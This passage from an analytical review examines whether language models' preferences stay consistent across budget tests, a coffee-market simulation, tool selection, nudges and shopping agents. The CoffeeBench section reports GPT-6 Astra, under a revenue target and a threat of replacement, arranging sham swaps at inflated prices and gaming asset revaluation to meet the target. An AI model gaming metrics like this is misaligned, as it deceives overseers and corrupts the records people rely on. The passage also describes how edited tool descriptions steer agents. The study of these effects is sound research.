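Each litmus test produces three scores. The litmus score records the trade-off the model makes. The reliability score measures how far this trade-off is a consistent tendency rather than noise. The competency score measures how well the model does on the same or a very similar task with only one clear goal. A model might choose an unequal assignment because it prefers efficiency, or because it couldn't find a more equal one. A high competency score makes the second explanation unlikely.

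Fish and colleagues report that the vast majority of recently released models scored high on both reliability and competency, and that newer models generally did better. This is evidence of internal consistency beyond one-off questions, because the efficiency test involves repeated interaction. But the reliability score isn't a CCEI, so comparing the two can't show whether a model is more consistent when assigning work than when dividing a budget.

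The researchers also reworded the patience test in 36 ways, which had little effect on the litmus score. By contrast, GPT-3.5 became much less consistent when Chen and colleagues reworded its prices in 2023. This suggests that newer models are less affected by rewording on single questions about money now or later, which make up the patience test. It doesn't show that an agent's trade-offs would stay consistent if the wording changed in the middle of a long task.

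There was some evidence that models' behavior in one domain predicted their behavior in another. Models that favored equality when assigning tasks also showed a stronger bias towards the US Democratic Party in two separate political evaluations. As with employees' insurance choices, this only requires the models to rank similarly in both domains.

### Running a coffee roaster

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a business. Its simulated market has two coffee farmers, two roasters and two shops, each run by a language model that can negotiate with any of the others. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days and tries to earn as much as possible. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually runs the other five firms. The results are from a version revised in November 2026.

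The table gives the roaster's average net income over three runs. "Other software" means the researchers changed the program that connects the model to its computer terminal.

| Who ran the roaster | Highest effort | Low effort | Highest effort, other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,705 | $17,009 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $4,538 | $15,486 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $453 | $12,194 |
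| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $5,559 | $3,720 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $4,164 | −$33 |
| Program with simple trading rules | $3,163 | – | $1,907 |
| Program that only waits | −$2,806 | – | −$2,806 |

Consistency is a poor basis for ranking these models, because the program that only waits behaves the same way every day and still loses $2,806, mostly on fixed costs. Opus's average more than doubled with different software, and Gemini went from a small loss to a profit when it reasoned less, though both results varied widely between runs. The instruction to maximize net income stayed the same, so skill, software and luck explain these differences better than a change in the models' preferences does.

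The two leaders both sold roasted coffee at high prices, but only Sonnet also pushed its suppliers' prices down, offering on average 15% less than the farmers asked. It paid about $4 per kilogram for unroasted beans, compared with $5 to $7 for the other models. The two farmers together made $3,100 in Sonnet's runs and $10,500 in Astra's, and the market as a whole earned about $10,000 less in Sonnet's. An agent's profit therefore doesn't measure how well it uses resources overall, since part of that profit may be money that others would otherwise have earned.

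Even within the same market, the best model depended on the role. Of the five models tested in shorter, 30-day runs, Sonnet did best as a roaster, Opus as a farmer and Astra as a shop, although the differences between the farmers were small compared with the variation between runs.

A GARP test on the roaster's purchases would be hard to interpret, because sensible buying depends on cash, storage space and what will happen next. Demand quadruples during a festival whose dates are announced, so a roaster that buys more beans just before it, when they cost more, may be planning well. A test that ignored the festival could count those purchases as evidence of inconsistent preferences.

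An agent has inconsistent preferences if it ranks the same outcomes differently at different times, even though it understands them and nothing relevant has changed. To show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent, researchers need to rule out mistakes, for example by spelling out the consequences or by testing the last round, as in the games. They also need to know what goal the agent is pursuing, because a very capable and consistent agent can ruin a business if its goal is bad.

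### When the target is wrong

Sugiura and colleagues tested the effect of a bad target in 30-day runs. They told the models running both roasters that the board required $20,000 in revenue, that a model would be replaced if it missed the target, and that profit was irrelevant to the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model that ran its rival.

In one run where Astra managed both roasters, they sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, but neither was better off. Astra proposed the same kind of swap when Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed the rival. Sonnet had the same target but declined on the grounds that the revenue would have no economic substance.

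The researchers then replaced the revenue target with a target of $8,000 in net income. In one version of the accounts, a firm could keep overpriced goods on its books at their purchase price. In the other, the simulation reduced their recorded value to market value at the end.

| Rival's model | Runs with a swap, revenue target | Net income target, no final revaluation | Net income target, final revaluation |
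|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Astra's behavior fits a stable goal quite well. It arranged swaps when they helped it meet the target and mostly stopped when the revaluation made them useless. In one run under the net income target, the two roasters sold each other a single kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. One of them later turned away orders from both shops. Refusing the orders made sense given the target, because roasting more coffee would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first and turned its price into an expense.

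When the accounts included the revaluation, the two Astra roasters stopped selling specialty coffee to the shops near the end of the run, then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. So the fall in the number of swaps doesn't mean that Astra had stopped trying to manipulate the accounts. The researchers counted only swaps at more than 1.5 times the most consumers would pay, so the count leaves out milder schemes.

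The target wasn't the only thing that affected Astra's behavior, however. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an external audit or prohibiting revenue without economic substance, the inflated swaps disappeared in all three runs of each version. The roaster's average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300, below the target. Astra may have obeyed the new sentence, or it may have taken it as a sign of what the board wanted. Either would be a reasonable response to new information and could come from consistent preferences.

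Gemini's results come closer to suggesting inconsistency, because it took part in a swap in two of three runs under the same revenue target. But the negotiations and market conditions differed between runs, so it may not have faced the same choice each time. Three runs is also a very small sample. A model that accepted swaps half the time would still make none in three runs one time in eight. Sonnet's record is stronger, with no swaps in nine runs across the three conditions, but the researchers did not test it under pressure running the roaster that Astra ran.

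## Choosing tools and buying through tools

A budget task states prices and quantities in numbers, but a model that picks a software tool or shops online has to judge many of its options from descriptions someone else wrote. Changing a description, a label or the order of the options often changes the model's choice, even when the options themselves stay the same. Whether this is inconsistent depends on what the model could reasonably infer from the change.

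### How a model picks a tool

A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a currency converter or a weather service. Under the usual protocols, the model receives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of required inputs. The model then writes a call with the tool's name and inputs, and another program runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model therefore chooses a tool before it gets any result, using a description written by the tool's publisher.

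Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could handle it, and added a second tool with the same inputs and function. The two tools' names differed only in a final 1 or 2. They edited one of the two descriptions, presented each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model called each tool correctly.

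When the tools' descriptions were identical, their order strongly affected which one the models called. GPT-4.1 correctly called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second.

The table shows how many times more often the models correctly called the edited tool than the original. Where the researchers tried several wordings, it gives the highest ratio.

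| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive claims about effectiveness and priority | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim that someone maintains the tool | 4.80 | 1.76 |
| Mention of a famous company or person | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Popularity figures | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
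| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The edits barely changed the share of requests the models handled correctly, which stayed near 80% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Qwen.

Faghih and colleagues then tested ten models on 658 requests, with the original description and nine edited versions competing against one another. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most sensitive of the ten to assertive claims, even though it is a reasoning model. It correctly called the tool with the assertive description in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so these figures may not hold for current models.

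The choices were also surprisingly orderly. For both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the results of the 45 possible pairings form a complete ranking of the ten descriptions. If each pairing had gone either way at random, a given model's results would form such a ranking about once in ten million times. These results are totals over hundreds of requests, and totals can hide contradictions between individual choices, as they did with moral judgments. Still, both models seem to have had fairly stable preferences about descriptions.

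However, the ranking predicts the size of the effect poorly. The assertive claim had won 87.2% to 0% on o4-mini, but the combined description, which included the same claim, beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

### Description as part of the option

If a model strictly prefers option x to option y under one pair of descriptions and y to x under another, no utility function over the options alone can fit both preferences.

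If utility can also depend on an option's description, and every new description creates a new option, then the same option never comes up twice and no set of choices can fail the test. The test therefore needs a rule about which changes of description may affect the choice. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a definition of rationality that includes invariance to irrelevant context, but the definition leaves open what counts as irrelevant.

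The tool study does not show a strict reversal. Both tools did the same thing, so a utility function over what tools do would assign them equal utility, and a model indifferent between them can pick either one for any reason. The large ratios also don't measure how much a model values a good description, because a model that rates one tool just 0.1% more likely to work should pick it every time. To measure that value, researchers could make the better-described tool slower or more expensive until the model switched to the other.

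A description can also be real evidence of a tool's quality. A tool that someone maintains is probably less likely to break, and the models could not know that the two tools were the same. Faghih and colleagues point out that nothing ensures a description matches what the tool does, and suggest giving models records of how each tool has performed for other agents. This is a good reason not to trust descriptions much, but it is still sensible for a model with no other information to use weak evidence to break a tie.

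This defense is much weaker when researchers know that the cue carries no information, when following it costs the user money, or when the user has told the model to ignore it. Experiments with nudges and online shops include all three conditions.

### Nudges in a game with known payoffs

A nudge steers a chooser by changing how the options are presented, without removing any of them. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested nudges on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using a game other researchers had designed for people.

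The player sees a table with prizes in the rows and baskets in the columns. Each prize is worth a stated number of points, but the table hides how many of each prize a basket contains. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B 20, a basket with six of A and four of B is worth 140. The player can spend points, usually 2 per cell, to reveal cells before choosing a basket. The models did this by calling functions, so the game tests tool use as well as choice. According to the earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), choosing at random earns an average of 150 points and optimal play earns about 184.

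The researchers compared the models with people who had played the same game.

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models that followed it more often | Models not significantly different from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | Seven models, 94–100% | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Random basket suggested before the first choice | 35% | Eight models | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
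| Random basket suggested after the first choice | 25% | Many models, 42–77% | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Highlighted prize that is not the most valuable | 57% | Eight models, 83–100% | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

Accepting the default was usually a good idea. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't labeled as the default. With the label, their average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points, less than a random chooser. It did far better by accepting the default every time. Its choices alone can't show whether it had a good reason to accept.

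The suggestions are better evidence, because the suggested basket was random. In the earlier version of the study, the suggestion also revealed the basket's largest cell for free. A high number in that cell is a reason to take the suggestion, but suggested baskets are still no better on average. A late suggestion deserves even less weight, because the player has already had a chance to find a good basket. Cherep and colleagues describe the models that accepted very few late suggestions, such as o3 Mini at 7%, as overreacting in the opposite direction, but rejecting those suggestions could equally be sensible. The models that gave up their first choice for a random basket 42% to 77% of the time are much harder to defend.

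Random suggestions barely changed people's earnings, which stayed at 171 to 174 points. Most models earned only 137 to 166, while GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people. The other models might have assumed the suggestions were informed, so the results could reflect too much trust rather than unstable preferences. In either case, someone who delegated a purchase to such a model would lose money.

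Highlighting is the least suitable nudge for testing consistency. It reduced the points deducted for revealing a prize's cells from 3 to 1, and a rational player should respond to that change. The models that overreacted weighed the value of the information poorly against the points deducted for it, but they weren't choosing differently between identical options.

The models did best when the nudge provided useful information. In another version of the game, the table showed six cells at the start. Either all six were random, or a mathematical model of human choice picked three of them to help a person earn as much as possible. Selecting cells this way raised people's average from 163 to 175 points. GPT-5's average rose from 172 to 180 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 157 to 176, but GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138. Sensitivity to presentation can therefore help a model that can tell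 which information is useful.

GPT-5's resistance to nudges also depended on how much it reasoned. With minimal reasoning, it accepted the default 99% of the time and the early suggestion 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did. Prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking or included examples of human play did not remove the sensitivity to nudges across the models. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that agents robust to nudges could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones. A company that reduces a model's reasoning to save money may therefore get an agent that is much easier to steer.

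More reasoning doesn't reduce every kind of influence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a screen interface. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time. Preselecting it raised this to 92% for agents without reasoning and 86% for those with high reasoning. But reasoning made the agents more susceptible to a nudge based on social influence.

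### Position, labels and price in an online shop

The game has known payoffs but doesn't resemble a real shop. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. An agent looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a customer who had stated no requirements. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. They made about 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

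They fitted a utility function in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. Multiplying the price by k lowers U by b ln k, where b is the agent's sensitivity to price. Adding a label changes U by t. The two effects cancel when

k = e^(t/b).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label has t = 1.060 and b = 1.623, so k is 1.92. A seller who gained that label could charge 92% more and be no less likely to make a sale than before. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

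| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

All three agents preferred lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. They were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers are estimated to be. Their choices could look quite rational if the layout never changed.

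The effect of position is harder to reconcile with a preference for the products themselves. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 chooses between two identical products in the same column, one costing 50% more. The estimates imply that it would buy the more expensive one 64% of the time if it were in the top row, but only 13% of the time if it were in the bottom row. This assumes that estimates from choices among eight products also apply to choices between two. If they do, moving the products changes which one the agent usually buys, and the user usually pays 50% more when the more expensive one is in the top row.

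The three agents favored different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Shops often put their best products first, so position could also be evidence of quality, but the agents disagreed about which positions were best. Allouah and colleagues also told the agents to ignore position, and this did not substantially reduce the effect. Even if position is informative, that doesn't justify an agent using it after the user has told it not to. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so it didn't come from how they read the page.

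The agents' responses to labels are weaker evidence of inconsistency. The researchers assigned "Overall Pick" at random, but the agents didn't know that, and in a real shop the label might well reflect sales or returns. Willingness to pay more for the label is consistent with a stable preference for quality, and further evidence is needed to show that 138% more is too much. The agents' lower opinion of sponsored products could also be reasonable.

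In some tests, the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, so the models had no reason to infer a difference in quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed to pick the cheapest listing in more than 63% of cases, and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Paying more for the same thing is inconsistent with any utility function that values money, although a 1% mistake costs little. Failures were much less common when the discount was 10%, and newer models generally did better.

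A model update can also change an agent's preferences, even when the shop stays the same. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. Sellers can also influence agents' choices, and have an incentive to do so. Rewriting one product's description raised its market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

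*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared shopping agents with people. Agents based on 17 models opened two product pages in a simulated store and added one product to the cart. In some trials, the researchers inserted a line under one product's title, such as a claim about expert approval, popularity or scarcity. Thirty people chose between the same pairs of products.

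People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points with product order, 5 with ratings, 9.4 with price and 9.9 with the added lines. Some effects on the agents' choices exceeded 90 points. The gap may be partly due to people choosing less predictably. People also responded weakly to ratings and price, which a careful shopper should consider, so their weak response to nudges isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment. Some of the added lines also changed the offer itself, for example with free shipping or a ban on returns, and a consistent shopper should respond to those changes.

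### Wording about the buyer

A cue can also describe the buyer rather than the products. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt first described the purchase as either hedonic (about enjoyment) or functional (about getting a job done). For example, the buyer might want a small treat or be making an ordinary purchase. The prices and product descriptions were the same in both cases, and the researchers tested both orders.

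The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product with a hedonic cue as with a functional one. With neither cue, the models' choices were much closer to those they made with the hedonic cue. So the difference came mostly from the functional cue, which made the models choose the premium product less often.

The theory behind the experiment gives a product the value

u = α_Q q − α_P p,

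where q is its quality, p is its price, and the two weights depend on the context. Suppose one jam costs $4 and scores 50 for quality, and another costs $7 and scores 70. The buyer should choose the better jam if a point of quality is worth more than 15 cents. If a hedonic cue raises that value from 10 cents to 20, the choice reverses although the jams haven't changed.

The models' choices stayed orderly under both kinds of cue. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44 points. Under the theory, a model should become both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality between the two contexts. Among the ten models for which Sun and colleagues could measure this change, it occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue.

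The cues described the buyer's situation, not the products, so evidence of product quality can't explain these results. But the cues could be evidence of what the buyer wants. Someone who asks for a treat probably does want something better than usual, and one of the functional cues mentioned not overpaying. A good assistant would take such remarks into account, so a change in the choice may be correct, just as an agent that buys for both a hospital and a discount shop would be right to choose differently for each.

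Reacting to the payment cue is harder to justify. The buyer paid with either a gift card or a checking account and could keep any unspent balance in both cases. Money left on a gift card is less useful than cash, which might justify spending a little more. The gift card raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, the smallest effect of the five types of cue. The largest effect, 248%, came from the cue about a treat, which revealed something about the buyer's wishes. Neither reasoning nor using a larger model reliably reduced the effect of context.

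## How far the domains can be compared, and what a direct test needs

Language models are almost perfectly consistent when they divide money but do worse on most other tests. The studies used different models and asked different questions, so their results may not form a single trend. The table compares the main studies. Its last column shows which claim each one tests: that choices are orderly within a domain (internal consistency), that a model has the same preferences in two settings (shared preferences), or that choices in one setting predict choices in another (prediction).

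| Study | Models and year | Kind of choice | Measure | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | Budgets for assets, dates, people and food | CCEI | Internal consistency |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | 12 models, 2026 | Portfolios | Six indices from 0 to 1 | Internal consistency |
| Song and colleagues | Ten Llama versions, 2025 | Pairs of gambles | Statistical evidence against transitivity | Internal consistency |
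| Seror | 39 models, 2024 | Moral survey with prices | CCEI against random choosers | Internal consistency |
| Wasson and colleagues | Five models, 2026 | Pairs of moral violations | Transitivity of choice probabilities | Internal consistency |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Five models, 2026 | Outcomes compared during writing tasks | Changes in rank and exchange rate | Shared preferences |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Seven models, 2026 | Writing for a prize | Share of comparisons won | Prediction |
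| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | Three models, 2026 | Questions and games | Fitted utility weights | Shared preferences and prediction |
| Faghih and colleagues | Ten models, 2025 | Tools with edited descriptions | Ratio of correct calls | Internal consistency |
| Allouah and colleagues | Claude, GPT and Gemini agents, 2025 | Products in an online shop | Price change that offsets a label or position | Internal consistency |

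The studies that test the same models in more than one setting examine whether preferences match across settings, or whether choices in one setting predict choices in another. The other studies test internal consistency within one kind of task. None of them compares how consistent a model is when allocating a budget with how consistent the same model is when making moral judgments or shopping.

A few models appear in more than one study, and their results conflict. In the 2025 replication of the budget experiment, GPT-4o was more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, which added a third, inferior portfolio to a pair, Llama was more consistent. Its odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed least of the twelve models, while GPT-4o's changed far more. Both tests are about money, so even within one domain, which model looks more consistent can depend on the test.

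Two tests can also share a name and measure different things. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model satisfies completeness if it answers with one of the letters on offer. Tak and colleagues also require it to choose the same option when the options are reordered. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second.

### A rule that always passes

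A simple rule makes high scores on budget tasks easier to reach. A model that spends half its income on each of two goods, whatever the goods are and whatever they cost, satisfies GARP on every possible set of budgets.

To see why, multiply the two quantities in a bundle. If the model has income m, faces prices p₁ and p₂, and spends a on good 1 and the rest on good 2, the product is

a(m − a) / (p₁p₂).

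The product of the two quantities is largest when a is half of m, so the model always buys the affordable bundle with the highest product. For example, with an income of 12 and prices of 1 and 2, it buys (6, 3), which has a product of 18. The bundle (4, 4) also costs 12, but its product is 16.

If the model's bundle A is revealed preferred to its bundle B, directly or through a chain, A's product must therefore be at least as high as B's. A GARP violation would also require A to have been strictly cheaper than B when the model bought B. But then A's product would have to be lower than B's, which is a contradiction, so the rule never violates GARP.

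A model could follow this rule without considering what the goods are, and it would still respond sensibly to prices by buying less of whatever became more expensive.

A question about which of two moral violations is worse has no prices, so the model can't answer it by splitting a budget. But it could use other shortcuts. For example, a model that always picked the option with the longer description would produce a perfectly consistent ranking of moral violations or software tools. Researchers could expose that rule by rewriting the descriptions. No change in prices can expose the half-and-half rule, so they have to change something else that should matter, such as how badly one of the recipients needs the money.

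### Random error and test power

A model can look inconsistent even if its preferences never change. If it has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong answer to 5% of pairwise questions, independently each time, it will produce a cycle on 4.75% of triples. A stricter test is whether all the answers about a set of options fit a single ranking.

| Options in the set | Random chooser passes | Fixed ranking with 5% errors passes |
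|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 12% | 74% |
| 7 | 0.24% | 47% |

The last column describes the same chooser in every row. If one study tested it on sets of five gambles and another on sets of seven moral violations, it would fail 26% of the gamble sets and 53% of the moral sets. The gap would come entirely from the size of the sets, but someone comparing the two rates might conclude that moral questions made the chooser less consistent.

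This kind of error doesn't explain the failures that Wasson and colleagues found with seven violations, because they read the model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. But it could affect any study where the model answers each question once.

Results also depend on how transitivity is defined. Song and colleagues found 11 failures, 10 of them on the stricter of their two definitions. When there are five options, only 5% of possible choice probabilities satisfy that definition.

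A tiny error can reverse the answer to a pairwise question between two options of nearly equal value, whereas a chooser can make much larger errors on a budget test without violating GARP. With an income of 10 and prices of (1, 2) in one round and (2, 1) in the next, a chooser who aims to spend half on each good violates GARP only if it puts more than two-thirds of its money into the more expensive good in both rounds. That means missing its target by more than a sixth of the budget each time. If the two budgets were more alike, smaller errors could cause a violation, but the CCEI would stay close to 1 because the chooser would waste little money.

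How much random error a language model makes depends partly on its settings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that a model's rule for picking a token is mathematically the same as adding random noise to a utility and choosing the highest total. If A and B are the only possible answers, the chance of A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)),

where u_A and u_B are the model's internal scores for the two answers and τ is the temperature. If A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, it picks A almost every time. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so a study at a temperature of 1 could find more violations than they did even if the model's preferences were equally stable.

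Noise can also raise a score. The index for the effect of a third portfolio is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds between the original two. Doubling the temperature halves D, which would raise an index of 0.5 to 0.73, although the model's internal scores are exactly the same. Llama's lead over GPT-4o on this index may therefore mean only that Llama's scores are closer together.

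### What reasoning changes

The studies also differ in whether the models could reason before they answered. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and the portfolio study used models that don't reason, while some of the agents that ran a coffee roaster reasoned at the highest setting. This matters because Tak and colleagues, in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning models satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often than other models did, across model families and sizes. They tested four axioms:

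- **Completeness:** The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped. The model failed if its choice changed or it declined to compare them.
- **Transitivity:** The model compared three options in pairs. In one case they were a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
- **Continuity:** The model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, its choice should have switched only once.
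- **Independence:** The researchers mixed the same third outcome into both options, which should not have changed the choice. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they later estimated preferences only for reasoning models.

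Part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the model to maximize its money, so each question had a correct answer that the model could calculate. Getting more of these right doesn't show that the model's own preferences became more stable. The completeness and transitivity tests are better evidence of stability because they didn't always state a goal. They also mixed economic and moral questions, so scoring the two subjects separately would provide a small version of the missing comparison, with the same models and the same test.

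Reasoning doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. When Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent".

Some differences in the models' answers between ways of asking also persisted. For everyday goods such as a mug or a notebook, every model that Tak and colleagues tested gave a lower average price when selling than when buying, the opposite of what people usually do. A model could rank the goods in the same order when buying and selling and still value each one differently.

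The same study shows that preferences can change a lot while consistency changes little. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt an emotion. This lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly, but when told to act afraid, the model almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the certain payment. If a new setting affects a model in this way, a test of internal consistency alone will mostly miss the change.

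### The closest existing study

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models the same test on two kinds of choice. In one part, the model chose which of two questions to answer. In the other, it chose which of two professional tasks to work on, such as one from real estate and one from manufacturing. It then had to start on whatever it had chosen, so its choice had a consequence. The researchers counted how often the choices among three options formed a cycle.

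More capable models had fewer cycles on the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Position bias, a preference for whichever option came first or second, may explain some of this, because the cycle count includes its effects. When the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions and −0.25 on the work tasks. The work-task correlation was based on 13 models and was far from significant, so it doesn't show whether the trend extends to those tasks.

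Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models in, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but the cause matters when testing whether its preferences carry over. The position bias did not carry over. By the study's estimates, Mistral Large would pick the second of two equally liked questions about 80% of the time, but the first of two equally liked tasks about 98% of the time. DeepSeek V3 would pick the second of two equally liked questions about 90% of the time but had almost no position bias on tasks.

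The models saw each pair once, at a temperature of 1, so random error could also have caused some of the cycles. Neither part involved dividing money, weighing harm to people or buying anything.

Other researchers have compared what models say they value with what they choose, which is different from comparing a model's consistency across domains. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of the gap between stated values and choices depends on how researchers elicit preferences.

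### An experiment with the same outcomes in every setting

To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers could make every choice lead to the same outcomes. Suppose three regions have patients waiting for the same treatment, and a model decides how many patients each region can treat. It makes this decision in four forms:

- **Portfolio:** It divides money among three funds, each of which pays a fixed return to one region's clinics.
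- **Moral allocation:** It divides a health budget among the three regions directly.
- **Compute budget:** It divides processor time among three programs, each of which arranges treatments for one region.
- **Tool calls:** It orders treatments through three tools, one for each region, which quote prices and deduct the cost from an account.

Each budget in one form would have a matching budget in each of the other three that allowed exactly the same combinations of patients. A model whose choices depended only on who gets treated should then choose the same three numbers in all four forms. Using three regions rather than two could also reveal cycles in which no two choices directly contradict each other.

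Forty-eight budgets in each form would be a reasonable start, with prices drawn at random from a continuous range. Andrews proves that with random prices, a CCEI of 1 rules out a GARP violation, but only if each choice depends solely on that round's prices and income and spends the whole budget. Each budget therefore needs a fresh session, and any unspent money should be lost.

Researchers would also fix the temperature and the amount of reasoning, vary the order of the regions, and word each form in three ways. Asking every question five times would show how much the model's answers vary by chance. This comes to 2,880 questions per model. Wang and colleagues gave each of their 20 models 2,520 forced choices and spent about $800 in total, so a test of this size should be affordable, although choices that need several tool calls would cost more.

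A model's choices could still differ in one of the forms for a good reason. A fund manager, for example, may have duties to investors that a health official doesn't have. Giving the model the same role and instructions in all four forms would remove much of this problem. Researchers should also ask the model how many patients each region would treat under a given choice. A wrong answer would suggest that the model misunderstood the form, which would make its choices there poor evidence about its preferences.

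Researchers should compare the model with simulated random choosers on the same budgets, first within each form and then across all four. The combined set should also contain 48 choices, 12 from each form, because adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it. Researchers should also compare the numbers of patients directly, because two quite different sets of preferences can sometimes produce a high combined score.

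| Scores within each form | All four forms combined | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| High for portfolios, clearly lower for another form | Any score | Internal consistency does not fully carry over |
| High in all four | Different numbers of patients for the same budget | The model is consistent in each form but has different preferences |
| High in all four | High score and nearly the same numbers of patients | No gap for this trade-off |
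| Low in all four | Low score | The model is inconsistent even about money |

Random error could produce the first result. To check, researchers could simulate a chooser with the preferences the model showed on portfolios and the amount of error it showed in the weaker form. If that chooser scored as low as the model did, error alone could explain the low score, without the model's preferences being less stable in that form. To check the second result, researchers could randomly shuffle the model's answers to each budget among the four forms. A real difference between forms should be larger than nearly all the differences that shuffling produces.

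The third result would show that there is no gap that matters only if the estimates were precise enough to rule one out. A model that spent a third of its budget on each region, whatever the patients' condition, would also produce this result, so the test should include some rounds in which the patients in one region are much sicker than those in the other regions. If a model's choices depend on the outcomes for patients, its allocation should usually change in those rounds, and by about the same amount in all four forms.

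## What inconsistency across domains means for exploitation

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. A model that is perfectly consistent within each of two contexts could still be open to one if its preferences differ between them. A trader would sell it an item in the context where it values the item more, then buy the item back for less in the other. Few current uses of language models meet the conditions for this trade, and no published experiment appears to have tried it on a deployed agent.

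### The money pump index

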